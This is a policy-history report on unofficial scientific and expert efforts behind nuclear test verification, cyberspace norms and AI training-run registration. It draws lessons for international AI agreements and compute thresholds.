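When the Soviet government resumed testing in February 1987, it insisted on switching off the stations around each of its own tests. A military officer flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, and delays in restarting them kept the stations down about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, since the purpose was to detect secret tests, and each shutdown gave NRDC advance notice of a test. He had a point, because a government that wanted to hide an explosion would have to leave the seismometers running. But the shutdowns also prevented the stations from recording the Soviet nuclear explosions that would have tested them best.

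The US government had no part in the project and was openly sceptical. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that NRDC officials "readily admit" that they wanted to push Reagan into negotiating a test ban. When five Soviet seismologists came to choose sites in Nevada, the government would let them visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred measuring system. The Soviet side refused, so its scientists spent their seven days in California, choosing the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

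To measure an explosion with CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The method works only if the inspectors know about a test in advance, so it can't detect secret ones. Lamb (1988) pointed out in *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* that such methods are irrelevant to a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine quote Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, as writing that some officials regarded these limitations "as virtues", because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a ban.

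Congress was more receptive. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House. The House then voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union continued its own halt, but the vote did not stop American testing. Von Hippel and colleagues say the project revived support for a test ban in Congress. They took part in the project, but the timing and Markey's use of the seismogram support their claim.

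### Did the project lead to the official agreement?

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Washington had wanted to use CORRTEX, while Moscow had wanted seismic measurement. The final plan allowed either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

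The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. CORRTEX gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency reported that the seismic method, which American officials had called unreliable, gave 140. The CORRTEX figures exceeded the limit by less than the method's claimed 30 percent margin of error, so they showed only that CORRTEX could produce the same kind of false alarm as seismology, not that the United States had cheated.

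A 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed both methods. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other country could place sensors in a nearby hole, use seismic stations inside the testing country, or do both. The Senate then approved the treaty, 16 years after it was signed.

Sceptics can argue that the official laboratories did the decisive work. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987, at their governments' request, and designed the experiment to overcome the dispute holding up ratification. Reagan, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), traced the experiment to the 1987 summit. The laboratories also had access to real nuclear explosions, which NRDC did not. But they wanted to measure the size of announced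 tests, whereas NRDC mainly wanted to detect secret ones.

The sceptics are probably right about the protocol. Its use of seismic measurement doesn't show NRDC's influence, because the two governments had already planned to rely mainly on seismology when they signed the treaty in 1974. The idea of seismic stations on Soviet territory wasn't new either. Khrushchev had accepted three in 1962, and in 1979 Moscow agreed to an American station near Obninsk in Russia, before Washington withdrew its own offer.

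NRDC has a better claim to have influenced what happened to the stations themselves. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work with 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. But IRIS, a consortium of American universities, had seen that the Soviet Union would now admit foreign instruments, and it negotiated its own agreement with the Soviet Academy. In April 1988 IRIS and the Geological Survey began a programme with about 20 planned stations. Van der Vink worked for IRIS and Paine for NRDC, so they had reason to emphasise this. Still, a private project had shown that access was possible, and the Geological Survey, a government agency, joined its successor within two years.

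It is harder to credit the project with the end of nuclear testing. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) attributes the closure of the Soviet site in Kazakhstan to public anger after an underground test leaked in 1989. In its account, American testing ended because Congress passed a law in 1992 and Hazel O'Leary, President Bill Clinton's energy secretary, refused to approve the 15 further tests that officials requested. The seismometers had made a ban look more practical, but the people who brought testing to an end had other reasons for wanting one.

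### Measuring a warhead on the *Slava*

On the flight home from a demonstration in Nevada in April 1988, Cochran and Velikhov discussed what to do next and chose a harder problem, cruise missiles at sea. Both navies had nuclear and conventional versions that often looked identical, and negotiators working on a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons could not agree on how to limit these missiles. The governments had promised in 1987 to run joint experiments on the subject, but Cochran complained in 1989 that the United States had done nothing and had opposed NRDC's attempt.

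Scientists also disagreed about how far away a detector could find a warhead. One Soviet academician claimed the range was kilometres, while a joint group of American and Soviet scientists calculated that it was tens of metres. They needed a real warhead to find out. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, recounts that Gorbachev ordered the military to provide one over the objections of Yuli Khariton, who ran a Soviet weapons laboratory. Khariton told this to von Hippel a few years later.

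On 5 July 1989 the cruiser *Slava* lay off Yalta with a single nuclear missile in a launch tube. The American team placed a germanium detector on the tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, which a germanium detector can measure precisely enough to identify the material. The Soviets allowed ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer stood by to enforce the limit. By adding periods for "setup" and calibration, the Americans collected about 24 minutes of data.

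Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) reported in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the detector counted 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck. The energies of the gamma rays showed that the warhead contained both uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. The team estimated that it could have identified them from about four metres away.

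Soviet scientists detected the warhead from much farther away by looking for neutrons from the plutonium. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) reports that two helicopters flew past the ship, at about 30 and 80 metres, and that instruments on both identified the correct launcher in under ten seconds. The Soviet navy had already used this system in 1978–79 to look for nuclear weapons on American ships, so the experiment also revealed a Soviet method of gathering intelligence.

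Two of the seven detectors failed. A large one on a vessel alongside could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity in the *Slava*'s steel, and another, on shore, was too far away. The successful methods also had limits. A layer of tungsten inside the launch tube could have hidden the gamma rays, although inspectors might then have noticed the tungsten. The experiment showed that detectors could confirm the presence of an ordinary, unshielded warhead, but not that they could confirm a ship had none.

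### How to check a weapon without revealing its design

The gamma rays that identify a warhead can also reveal how it is built. Some pass through other parts of the weapon on their way out, and each material absorbs some energies more than others. An analyst can therefore use the pattern of absorption to infer the thickness and arrangement of the parts.

Fetter and colleagues tried this with their own data and concluded that it would not expose sensitive details, because many different designs, with anywhere from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, fitted equally well. But they knew little about real weapons. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, compared the data with a library of American designs to find the best match. Cochran heard that they had identified the general type of warhead, a two-stage design that used highly enriched uranium. He thought this harmless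 to Soviet security, but the Russian weapons laboratories disagreed with his team's claim that such measurements were safe. How much a measurement reveals depends on what the person reading it already knows, which the host can't be sure of.

Even the American team unintentionally learned from traces of uranium-232 that the Soviet Union had made the weapon's uranium from used reactor fuel.

The usual answer to this problem is an information barrier, a device that makes a full measurement but shows the inspector only whether the object passed. Suppose two countries agree that a warhead must contain more than a certain amount of plutonium. A detector and a small computer sit inside a sealed, shielded box. The computer compares the measurement with that amount, lights a green or red lamp, and then erases the data.

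The host needs to trust that the box doesn't secretly store or transmit the measurement, while the inspector needs to trust that the host hasn't rigged it to show green every time. To address both concerns, they can agree on a simple design, build several copies, and choose at random which to use and which to take apart. They can also test the box on materials whose contents both sides know. These precautions work better when the device is simple, because a complicated computer has more places to hide tampering.

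Fetter and colleagues suggested a detector that records gamma rays at only a few useful energies. It would reveal less than a full measurement, but it could still have revealed the use of reactor fuel, because gamma rays at one of the four proposed energies, 2614 kiloelectronvolts, come from the decay of uranium-232.

### What made the experiments possible, and whether AI is similar

Both projects relied on well-understood physics. Underground explosions shake the ground, and plutonium always emits gamma rays at the same energies. According to an abstract from a history of science congress, iCHSTM (2013), the seismic problem was hardly a "brain-taxing" one for scientists, who were already discussing it.

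AI has no equally settled signal. Electricity use and heat can show that a data centre is busy but not what it is doing, and the operator can alter the software to disguise a training run. Prototype checking tools exist, but an AI information barrier would also need a rule as simple as "contains plutonium". A limit on total compute might be simple enough, if the device could count all the relevant chips. A rule against deceptive or power-seeking AI would be much harder to check with a device that shows only a green or red light.

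The second condition was political protection. Velikhov could reach Gorbachev, who wanted a test ban and could overrule both the Politburo's doubters and Khariton. The American government was mostly hostile, but it granted an export licence for the seismometers in little more than a week. Enthusiasm from one government and tolerance from the other were enough for a demonstration. Today's AI dialogues include scientists who have briefed senior Chinese officials, but there is no public evidence that any of them could persuade a leader to open a sensitive data centre.

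Access may be easier to arrange for AI, at least at first. Scientists could test an AI monitoring device on rented chips or a university's computers, whereas nobody could properly test a warhead detector without a warhead. The seismologists similarly started 200 kilometres from the test site. Eventually, sceptical officials would want to know whether the device worked in a leading company's data centre, on a model someone would have reason to hide. Testing it there would need the company's permission as well as the government's.

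A demonstration also seems to need negotiators who can use it. The seismic project had a signed treaty with a numerical limit and an active dispute over whether one side was breaking it. But in September 1989, two months after the Black Sea experiment, the negotiators set aside the question of cruise missiles at sea. That December General Colin Powell, the top US military officer, rejected Cochran's suggestion that both navies take their short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove them anyway, without a treaty or any joint inspection.

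The United States and China have not agreed on a limit for training compute, so scientists who built a device to check compliance with one would have to guess what it should measure. Their work might still be useful later. Cochran noted in 2011 that the *Slava* data were still the only unclassified gamma-ray measurements of this kind from a nuclear warhead, and they were available to anyone designing a future inspection.

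## How a nongovernmental commission wrote cyberspace norms that states adopted

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of former officials, engineers and scholars, drafted text for governments to adopt, whereas the American and Soviet scientists had given them measurements. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission wrote eight norms, which are standards of behaviour that governments accept voluntarily. A French-led declaration and a European law incorporated one of them, on protecting the internet's shared infrastructure, and a United Nations report reflects it in part. This transfer is unusually easy to trace because anyone can compare the texts word by word.

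### Who sat on the Commission and who paid for it

The Commission grew out of a 2015 intergovernmental conference on cyberspace in The Hague. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, organised a preparatory session on peace and security, then got backing for a longer project from Microsoft, the Dutch foreign ministry and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. The Dutch foreign minister, Bert Koenders, was the Commission's patron when it began work in February 2017.

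The Commission had 28 commissioners from 16 countries, according to its final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019). The chairs were Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security; Latha Reddy, a former deputy national security adviser of India; and, for part of the time, Marina Kaljurand, a former foreign minister of Estonia. Other members included the political scientist Joseph Nye; Jeff Moss, the founder of the hacker conference DEF CON; two Chinese members; and a Russian. Another commissioner, Marietje Schaake, was a serving Member of the European Parliament, so the Commission was not purely unofficial. But it had no mandate from any government or the UN, and the digital-rights group EFF called it an "official-sounding body".

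By the end of the commission's work, its main funders were the Dutch and French foreign ministries, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, Microsoft, the Internet Society and Afilias, a company that ran internet domain registries. Switzerland, Estonia and Japan also contributed. Afilias had a seat on the management board, "overseeing and supporting the work of Commissioners", according to its announcement on CircleID, *Afilias Endorses Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace Final Report* (2019).

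### How the commissioners drafted

The commissioners started with specific dangers, wrote a norm for each, and left general principles until later. They met alongside conferences that diplomats, engineers or hackers were already attending, commissioned more than 20 studies, and consulted a mailing list of over 200 experts.

The commission also published its norms in stages. It released the norm on the internet's core in New Delhi in November 2017, the one on elections in Bratislava in May 2018, and the other six as a "Singapore" package in November 2018. Governments therefore had short texts to work with well before the final report appeared in November 2019.

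The commissioners observed that a very precise norm may not win consensus and may leave gaps, while a vague one gives nobody clear guidance. Anyone writing a red line for AI would recognize this problem. The commissioners kept each norm to a sentence or two and put the definitions and exceptions in background notes. This made the norms easy to copy, but a government could adopt a norm without its notes.

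### The public core, from New Delhi to New York

The "public core" is the set of shared systems that keep the internet as a whole working. One example is the domain name system, which turns a name such as a bank's web address into the number computers use to find it. Another is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for data. A large attack on either could cut off hospitals and banks in countries outside the attacker's dispute.

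The commissioners credit Dennis Broeders, a Dutch researcher who published the book *The Public Core of the Internet* in 2015, as an early proponent of the idea. They turned it into a rule and worked out what it covered. *Global Commission Proposes Definition of the Public Core of the Internet* describes how a working group developed the definition by asking experts to score different kinds of infrastructure from zero to ten by how much each deserved protection.

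The rule first appeared in the Commission's *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* (2017). A year later it was in the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration that France opened to governments, companies and civil society. It then appeared in the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) and in *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2021), a report by a UN working group open to all member states.

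| Text | Key words | What the text commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Global Commission's Call, November 2017 | "should not conduct or knowingly allow activity that intentionally and substantially damages" the core | States and others should refrain from such attacks and not knowingly allow them |
| Paris Call (French Foreign Ministry), November 2018 | "Prevent activity that intentionally and substantially damages" the core | Signatories are willing to work together to prevent such attacks |
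| European Union Act, April 2019 | "sustaining the general availability or integrity of the public core" | The EU's cybersecurity agency helps governments and EU bodies to develop policies |
| United Nations report, March 2021 | activities that "impact the general availability or integrity of the Internet" | States regard these as "a real and growing concern" |

The phrase "general availability or integrity" is in all four texts, though the verb changed. The phrase is unusual enough that the Commission almost certainly influenced the wording.

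The Paris Call kept the description of the forbidden act almost unchanged but dropped the instruction to refrain from it. Signatories instead affirmed their "willingness to work together" to prevent attacks. That presumably includes not carrying out attacks themselves, but a government that signed was mainly promising to help stop others.

The EU Act is the only one of the four that is binding law, but it gives a task to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than prohibiting attacks. It also leaves defence and national security to the member states, so it places no new limits on their military hackers. Its preamble describes the core as the internet's "main protocols and infrastructure" and lists a few examples, such as the domain name system. By 2019, the Commission's own definition had grown to include data centres and widely used software. The EU had adopted the norm's concept and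 phrase but not its prohibition, although Schaake spoke of "the EU's adoption of the norm" in the Commission's announcement, *European Union Embeds Protection of the Public Core of the Internet* (2019).

The UN working group dropped even the term "public core." It needed consensus and reached it only by splitting its draft into a report of agreed conclusions and a separate chair's summary of proposals without universal support, as ICT4Peace's *The OEWG Final Report* (2021) explains.

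The UN text can also be read more favourably. It concerns attacks on critical infrastructure, and UN members had already agreed in 2015 that states should not damage such infrastructure in breach of international law. The commissioners had complained that nobody knew whether the internet's core counted. The 2021 report suggests that it can, although the same paragraph lets each state decide what to designate as critical. The Dutch delegation welcomed the passage as protection for the public core, according to Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of the third session of the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG)*.

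The wording became weaker as it needed the consent of more governments, particularly rivals. The Paris Peace Forum's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* lists more than 1,200 supporters of the call, including 80 states. But the United States, Russia and China, which have some of the most capable military hackers, did not join at first, and the United States joined only in 2021. All three could block consensus at the UN, where the text is weakest.

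On 20 January 2026 (Sheridan, 2026, *Strengthening Europe's digital defenses*), the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act to replace the 2019 one. The draft again gives ENISA the task of helping to protect the public core. It keeps the borrowed phrase, changing only "availability or integrity" to "availability and integrity".

### Elections and the other six norms

The election norm was weakened more by the time states adopted it. The Commission wrote in 2018 that nobody should pursue, support or allow cyber operations meant to disrupt "the technical infrastructure essential to elections, referenda or plebiscites", such as voter rolls and voting machines. Signatories of the Paris Call promised to "strengthen our capacity to prevent malign interference by foreign actors" in elections. Unlike the Commission's norm, this promise doesn't bar signatories from carrying out such operations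 themselves. The 2021 UN report merely lists attacks that undermine trust in electoral processes among its concerns.

It is also harder to credit the Commission with the election norm, because governments already knew from Russian interference in the 2016 American election that elections were vulnerable. The United States had designated its election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, a month before the Commission began work.

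The other six norms fared as follows in the Paris Call:

| The Commission's norm | Nearest equivalent in the Paris Call |
|---|---|
| Nobody should tamper with products before release if this could destabilise cyberspace | A general aim to make products and supply chains more secure, with no ban on tampering |
| Nobody should take over the public's devices to form botnets (networks of hijacked machines) | None |
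| Governments should have an open procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws they discover, and should normally disclose them | None for governments, only general encouragement of responsible disclosure |
| Developers should prevent and fix serious flaws in important products | The same general aim on product security |
| Governments should pass laws to ensure basic cyber hygiene, such as routine security measures | Support for better hygiene, without mention of laws |
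| Private groups should not conduct offensive cyber operations, and governments should stop them | Steps to prevent companies and others from "hacking-back" at people who attack them |

In *Global Commission Signs the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, the Commission counted six of its eight norms in the Paris Call. By a stricter count, only two kept most of their substance, the one protecting the public core of the internet and the one limiting private hacking. Four others, including the one on elections, appear only as general aims. The norms on botnets and on disclosing security flaws do not appear.

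The failures may have a common cause, which is that governments didn't want to give up methods they found useful. Intelligence agencies use undisclosed flaws to break into their targets' computers, and the commissioners acknowledged that governments might also find it useful to tamper with products their adversaries buy. Promising to disclose the flaws they relied on would have required governments to give up much more than the little they gave up by promising to stop companies from hacking back.

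Even the match on private hacking is weak evidence of influence. The Commission published that norm in the same month as the Paris Call and did not ask for public comment until December. French officials may have seen a draft, since their ministry helped fund the Commission, or they may have reached the same view independently. A 2024 EU law that sets security requirements for products with digital elements also resembles the Commission's norm for developers, but nothing connects the law to the Commission.

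### Did the sponsors get back their own ideas?

Critics can reasonably suspect that the funders used the Commission to promote views they already held. The public core was a Dutch idea, and the Dutch foreign ministry was involved from the start. France paid for the Commission's work and then put the norm into its own declaration. The final report had an unusually official launch for an independent document. The Dutch and French foreign ministers presented it in Paris with David Koh, the head of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, according to *GCSC Final Report now available in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish* (2020). Three weeks later Koh chaired the UN working group's consultation with companies and civil society.

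The corporate funders had interests too. Afilias ran domain registries, which the Commission's definition of the public core includes. Microsoft would benefit if governments had to report flaws in its software instead of exploiting them.

But there is no sign that the funders dictated the text, and some of it was inconvenient for them. The norm for developers would place duties on Microsoft. The ban on attacking the core would apply to French and Dutch military hackers as much as to Russian ones, which may be why the governments' own versions are softer. The campaign group Access Now also helped draft the Paris Call, according to Fortune (2018), so the Commission was not the only outside influence on it.

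The sponsors most likely wanted partners more than deniability, since ministers who wanted to be able to disown an idea would not have launched the report in person. The Commission put American, Indian, Chinese and Russian names on a Dutch idea, which the Dutch government could not have done alone. Pugwash had done much the same for the sealed seismic stations. The Commission therefore has a strong claim to the wording of the public-core norm but a weak claim to the idea.

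The Commission also had unusually direct access to governments. Schaake sat in the parliament that passed the Cybersecurity Act, although the Commission's announcement does not say who put the phrase into the bill. The French ministry could add the norm to a declaration it was already preparing. Most unofficial groups have to persuade a government to use their text, but the Commission already had several governments as partners.

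### Evidence on compliance

A government adopts a norm by endorsing a text that contains it, and complies by changing its behavior or by continuing to refrain from attacks that would be useful. The evidence about compliance is poor.

In a footnote to their 2017 Call, the commissioners said the norms are voluntary but hoped that norms might over time "crystallize into international law". Nobody verifies compliance, and the final report does not propose inspections. It relies on attribution, which means working out after an attack who was responsible, and on governments then imposing consequences. The commissioners wanted standard methods for collecting evidence and faster decisions about whom to blame. They also wanted independent organisations to publish records of violations, because reporting "tends to be anecdotal rather than comprehensive". They conceded that "past efforts to enforce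 norms have had limited success".

The Commission's secretariat closed after publishing a last series of papers in December 2021, according to HCSS's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*, so the Commission did not do this work itself.

Years of adopting norms did not reduce cyberattacks overall. In the 2021 UN report, states agreed that harmful incidents were becoming more frequent and more sophisticated. In its January 2026 proposal, the European Commission wrote that incidents had "surged" since the 2019 Act and that supply-chain attacks by criminals and states had "intensified". These statements cover cyberattacks of every kind and do not measure compliance with any one norm.

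The public core itself has held up better. No government is known to have brought down the internet's routing or naming systems worldwide. This is only weak evidence that the norm works, because attackers use the same internet as their victims and have their own reasons to keep it running. The norm also forbids very little. According to the Commission's notes, it applies only to actions that substantially affect the general population, and governments that support it may still carry out smaller operations. For example, a spy who redirects one ministry's traffic could claim to be complying.

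An attack in February 2022 shows how hard it would be to judge a violation. As Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers in Ukraine and other European countries to a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. The United States and the EU blamed Russia. The Commission's definition of the core includes wireless systems that serve the public, which could cover the satellite network. But it excludes cable systems that serve only one company's customers, and Russia could argue that the same exception should apply to a satellite. Russia could also argue that the damage was not "substantial" for the internet as a whole. No court or inspector is responsible for settling such questions, and the texts that governments adopted do not include the definition.

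### What this means for AI agreements

The public-core norm appeared in the Paris Call after 12 months, in the EU Act after 17 and, in weaker form, in the UN report after 40. Governments do not usually adopt vague or unwelcome ideas that quickly, so the case supports the view that unofficial groups can supply them with usable text. It also suggests that it helps to do what the Commission did, which was to write a rule short enough to copy, publish it before finishing its other work, and have some members and funders who were already involved in official drafting. IDAIS statements cover more subjects at once, and the governments that would have to adopt them are not known to fund them. Campaigns such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for international limits on AI, could try the Commission's approach.

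The Commission never designed an inspection system, and no government that adopted its wording added one. Participants in a dialogue who want an AI rule to be checkable will probably have to work out the verification method themselves and put it in the text that governments are asked to sign, instead of in the notes.

The omission would also matter more for AI. If someone brought down the domain name system, everybody would notice within minutes, and the argument would be about who did it and why. A forbidden training run causes no such disruption, so the other government might not learn of it until the finished model was in use, if ever. Until then, it could not tell whether the promise had been broken.

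## Registering training runs and reporting compute

A government can't inspect or limit a training run that it doesn't know about. The IDAIS scientists therefore asked for registration at each of their first three meetings, between October 2023 and September 2024. Several governments now require developers to report something about their largest models, but the dates and wording suggest that governments mostly got the idea elsewhere. Training compute, the usual measure for deciding which models to cover, is becoming less reliable.

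### What the scientists asked for

CHAI published the Oxford clause in 2023. The later versions are in two 2024 IDAIS statements, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Beijing meeting, and *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting.

| Meeting | What developers would register | Who would run the register | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
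| Oxford, October 2023 | "the creation, sale or use of models", including open-source copies and derivatives | National governments | "a certain capability threshold" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI models and training runs | National governments, starting immediately | "certain compute or capability thresholds" |
| Venice, September 2024 | Models, with unspecified "disclosures" | National AI safety authorities, with an international body to ensure that states take part | None for registration |

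The Oxford clause covers the most activity. Read literally, it would require anyone who downloaded a powerful open-source model and ran it at home to register. The requirement also depends on a model's capability, which a developer can measure properly only once the model exists, so registering its "creation" in advance would be difficult. The English text refers to one threshold and the Chinese text to several.

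In Beijing the scientists added training runs and compute, which made early registration possible. They said the register should let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and give them "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

The Venice statement is more ambitious about institutions but less precise about registration. It proposes an international body to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including registration and "tripwires", which it does not define. The statement mentions training runs only in a passage on research, which suggests that future methods may let states verify each other's "declarations of significant training runs".

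None of the three statements sets a numerical threshold for registration. They also leave open when a developer must register, what it must disclose, whether later fine-tuning counts towards the total, and whether military laboratories are included. If a Chinese company trained a model with 5×10²⁵ operations and told nobody, American and Chinese officials could not use these clauses to decide whether it should have registered.

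The omissions matter less if the clauses are advice to national lawmakers, who would have to choose a number anyway and revise it as the technology changed. But a lawmaker who already wanted a register would learn little from the clauses about how to design one.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer has to decide how many chips to use, and for how long, before it starts training. It therefore knows roughly how much compute a model will take months before anyone can test what the model can do. For a standard language model, engineers use the estimate

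training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 4×10¹¹ parameters and 1.5×10¹³ training tokens therefore takes

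6 × (4×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³) = 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but below California's of 10²⁶. The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, and it leaves out the reinforcement learning that usually follows the first stage of training. California counts this later work, so the model in the example would cross the 10²⁶ threshold if its developer used another 6.4×10²⁵ operations to improve it.

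Large training runs are also expensive, so few companies can afford them. Suppose an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then occupy 25,000 chips for almost four months and cost about $140 million. These figures are rough, but at anything near that price, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not affect universities or most start-ups.

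California's law requires the California Department of Technology to review the state's definitions every year and lists three criteria for a good one. Developers should be able to tell early whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because developers usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. When Anthropic released some information in December 2026, it said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute its models used.

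### What the laws require

The rules differ in what brings a developer under them and in what it then has to report.

| Rule | Trigger | What developers report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training plans, security measures and safety-test results, to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
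| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A notification to the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that a model will cross it | These duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Public transparency reports and safety plans; serious incidents, to the state | In force since January 2026 |
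| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Public safety plans; serious incidents, to the state | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| China's filing system (2023) | Offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | A security assessment and details of the algorithm, to the internet regulator | In force |

The American order came closest to the register that the scientists proposed in Beijing, because companies had to report training that was under way or planned. It also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

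The EU's notification rule is now the nearest equivalent. A company must notify the Commission before training ends if it knows from its plans that a model will exceed 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The AI Act also lets the company argue that its model is not dangerous despite the compute, and lets the Commission apply the same rules to a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

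California has no register of training runs. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers that pass only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They dropped independent audits planned for 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to a further analysis for the California Assembly (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed laws whose main elements are also transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

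China's system has a different purpose. A company files when it is about to offer a service to the public, and the regulator is largely concerned with the content the service might produce. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore train a very powerful model for its own use without filing.

Governments have shown that they can collect reports from their own companies. This requires little more than arithmetic, a form and a penalty for false reports, so in that sense the proposal was technically ready in 2023. But no major power now keeps the register of models and training runs that the Beijing statement describes.

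### Who had the idea first

President Biden signed the American order on 30 October 2023. The scientists had met near Oxford earlier that month but didn't publish their statement until 31 October. Someone could have briefed the White House between the meeting and the signing, but its staff had been preparing the order since at least July. The content doesn't match well either, because the scientists asked for a capability threshold, while the order set a specific compute threshold.

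Both ideas had been circulating for months. In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, and two co-authors published an article with the Carnegie Endowment calling for a national registry of large AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues published the same month, gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a simple threshold. Hadfield then went to Ditchley Park and signed the Oxford statement, so the registry idea, at least, seems to have entered the dialogue with her.

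The Beijing statement's proposal on market access has a similar history. Countries would have access to global markets only if an international audit found their AI regulations good enough. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had proposed much the same arrangement the previous August. Under that plan, an international organisation would certify countries instead of individual companies, and members could refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. Robert Trager later signed the Beijing statement.

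In Europe, the compute threshold emerged from negotiations over the AI Act. ORCG, a research group on catastrophic risks, describes in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* how support for stricter rules for the most powerful models was almost absent at the start but grew during 2023. The presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, then proposed a category of "very capable" models, and ORCG suggested using compute to define it. Nothing connects the threshold to IDAIS. China's filing rules took effect in August 2023, two months before the first IDAIS meeting, so the dialogue can't have inspired them.

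California's definition refers to "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". The same phrase appears word for word in Biden's order, so California almost certainly took its threshold from there. The source of the law's other provisions is less certain. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from July 2025, credits a group of experts convened by the governor. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's leaders, had signed the Venice statement as president of the Carnegie Endowment, and he might have brought ideas from Venice. But he was also one of Hadfield's co-authors in July 2023, so he had supported a registry before IDAIS existed.

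Hadfield advised on a set of recommendations that California published in November 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory independent testing at every stage of training among them, and the Oxford statement had also called for independent audits. The same people have worked on both unofficial statements and official policy, but there is no sign that they changed their minds about registration at the meetings, or that officials listened to them because of IDAIS.

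The dialogue may still have helped registration by getting Chinese scientists to endorse a Western proposal, much as Pugwash helped the proposal for seismic stations. If so, the effect should appear in China, but China's filing system still doesn't consider compute.

### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

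10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. The factor *g* is hard to measure, because researchers have to compare models that were tested in different ways. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale and estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, the 10²⁶ capability needs about 1.7×10²⁵ after one year and 2.8×10²⁴ after two. It falls below even the EU's threshold in about 15 months.

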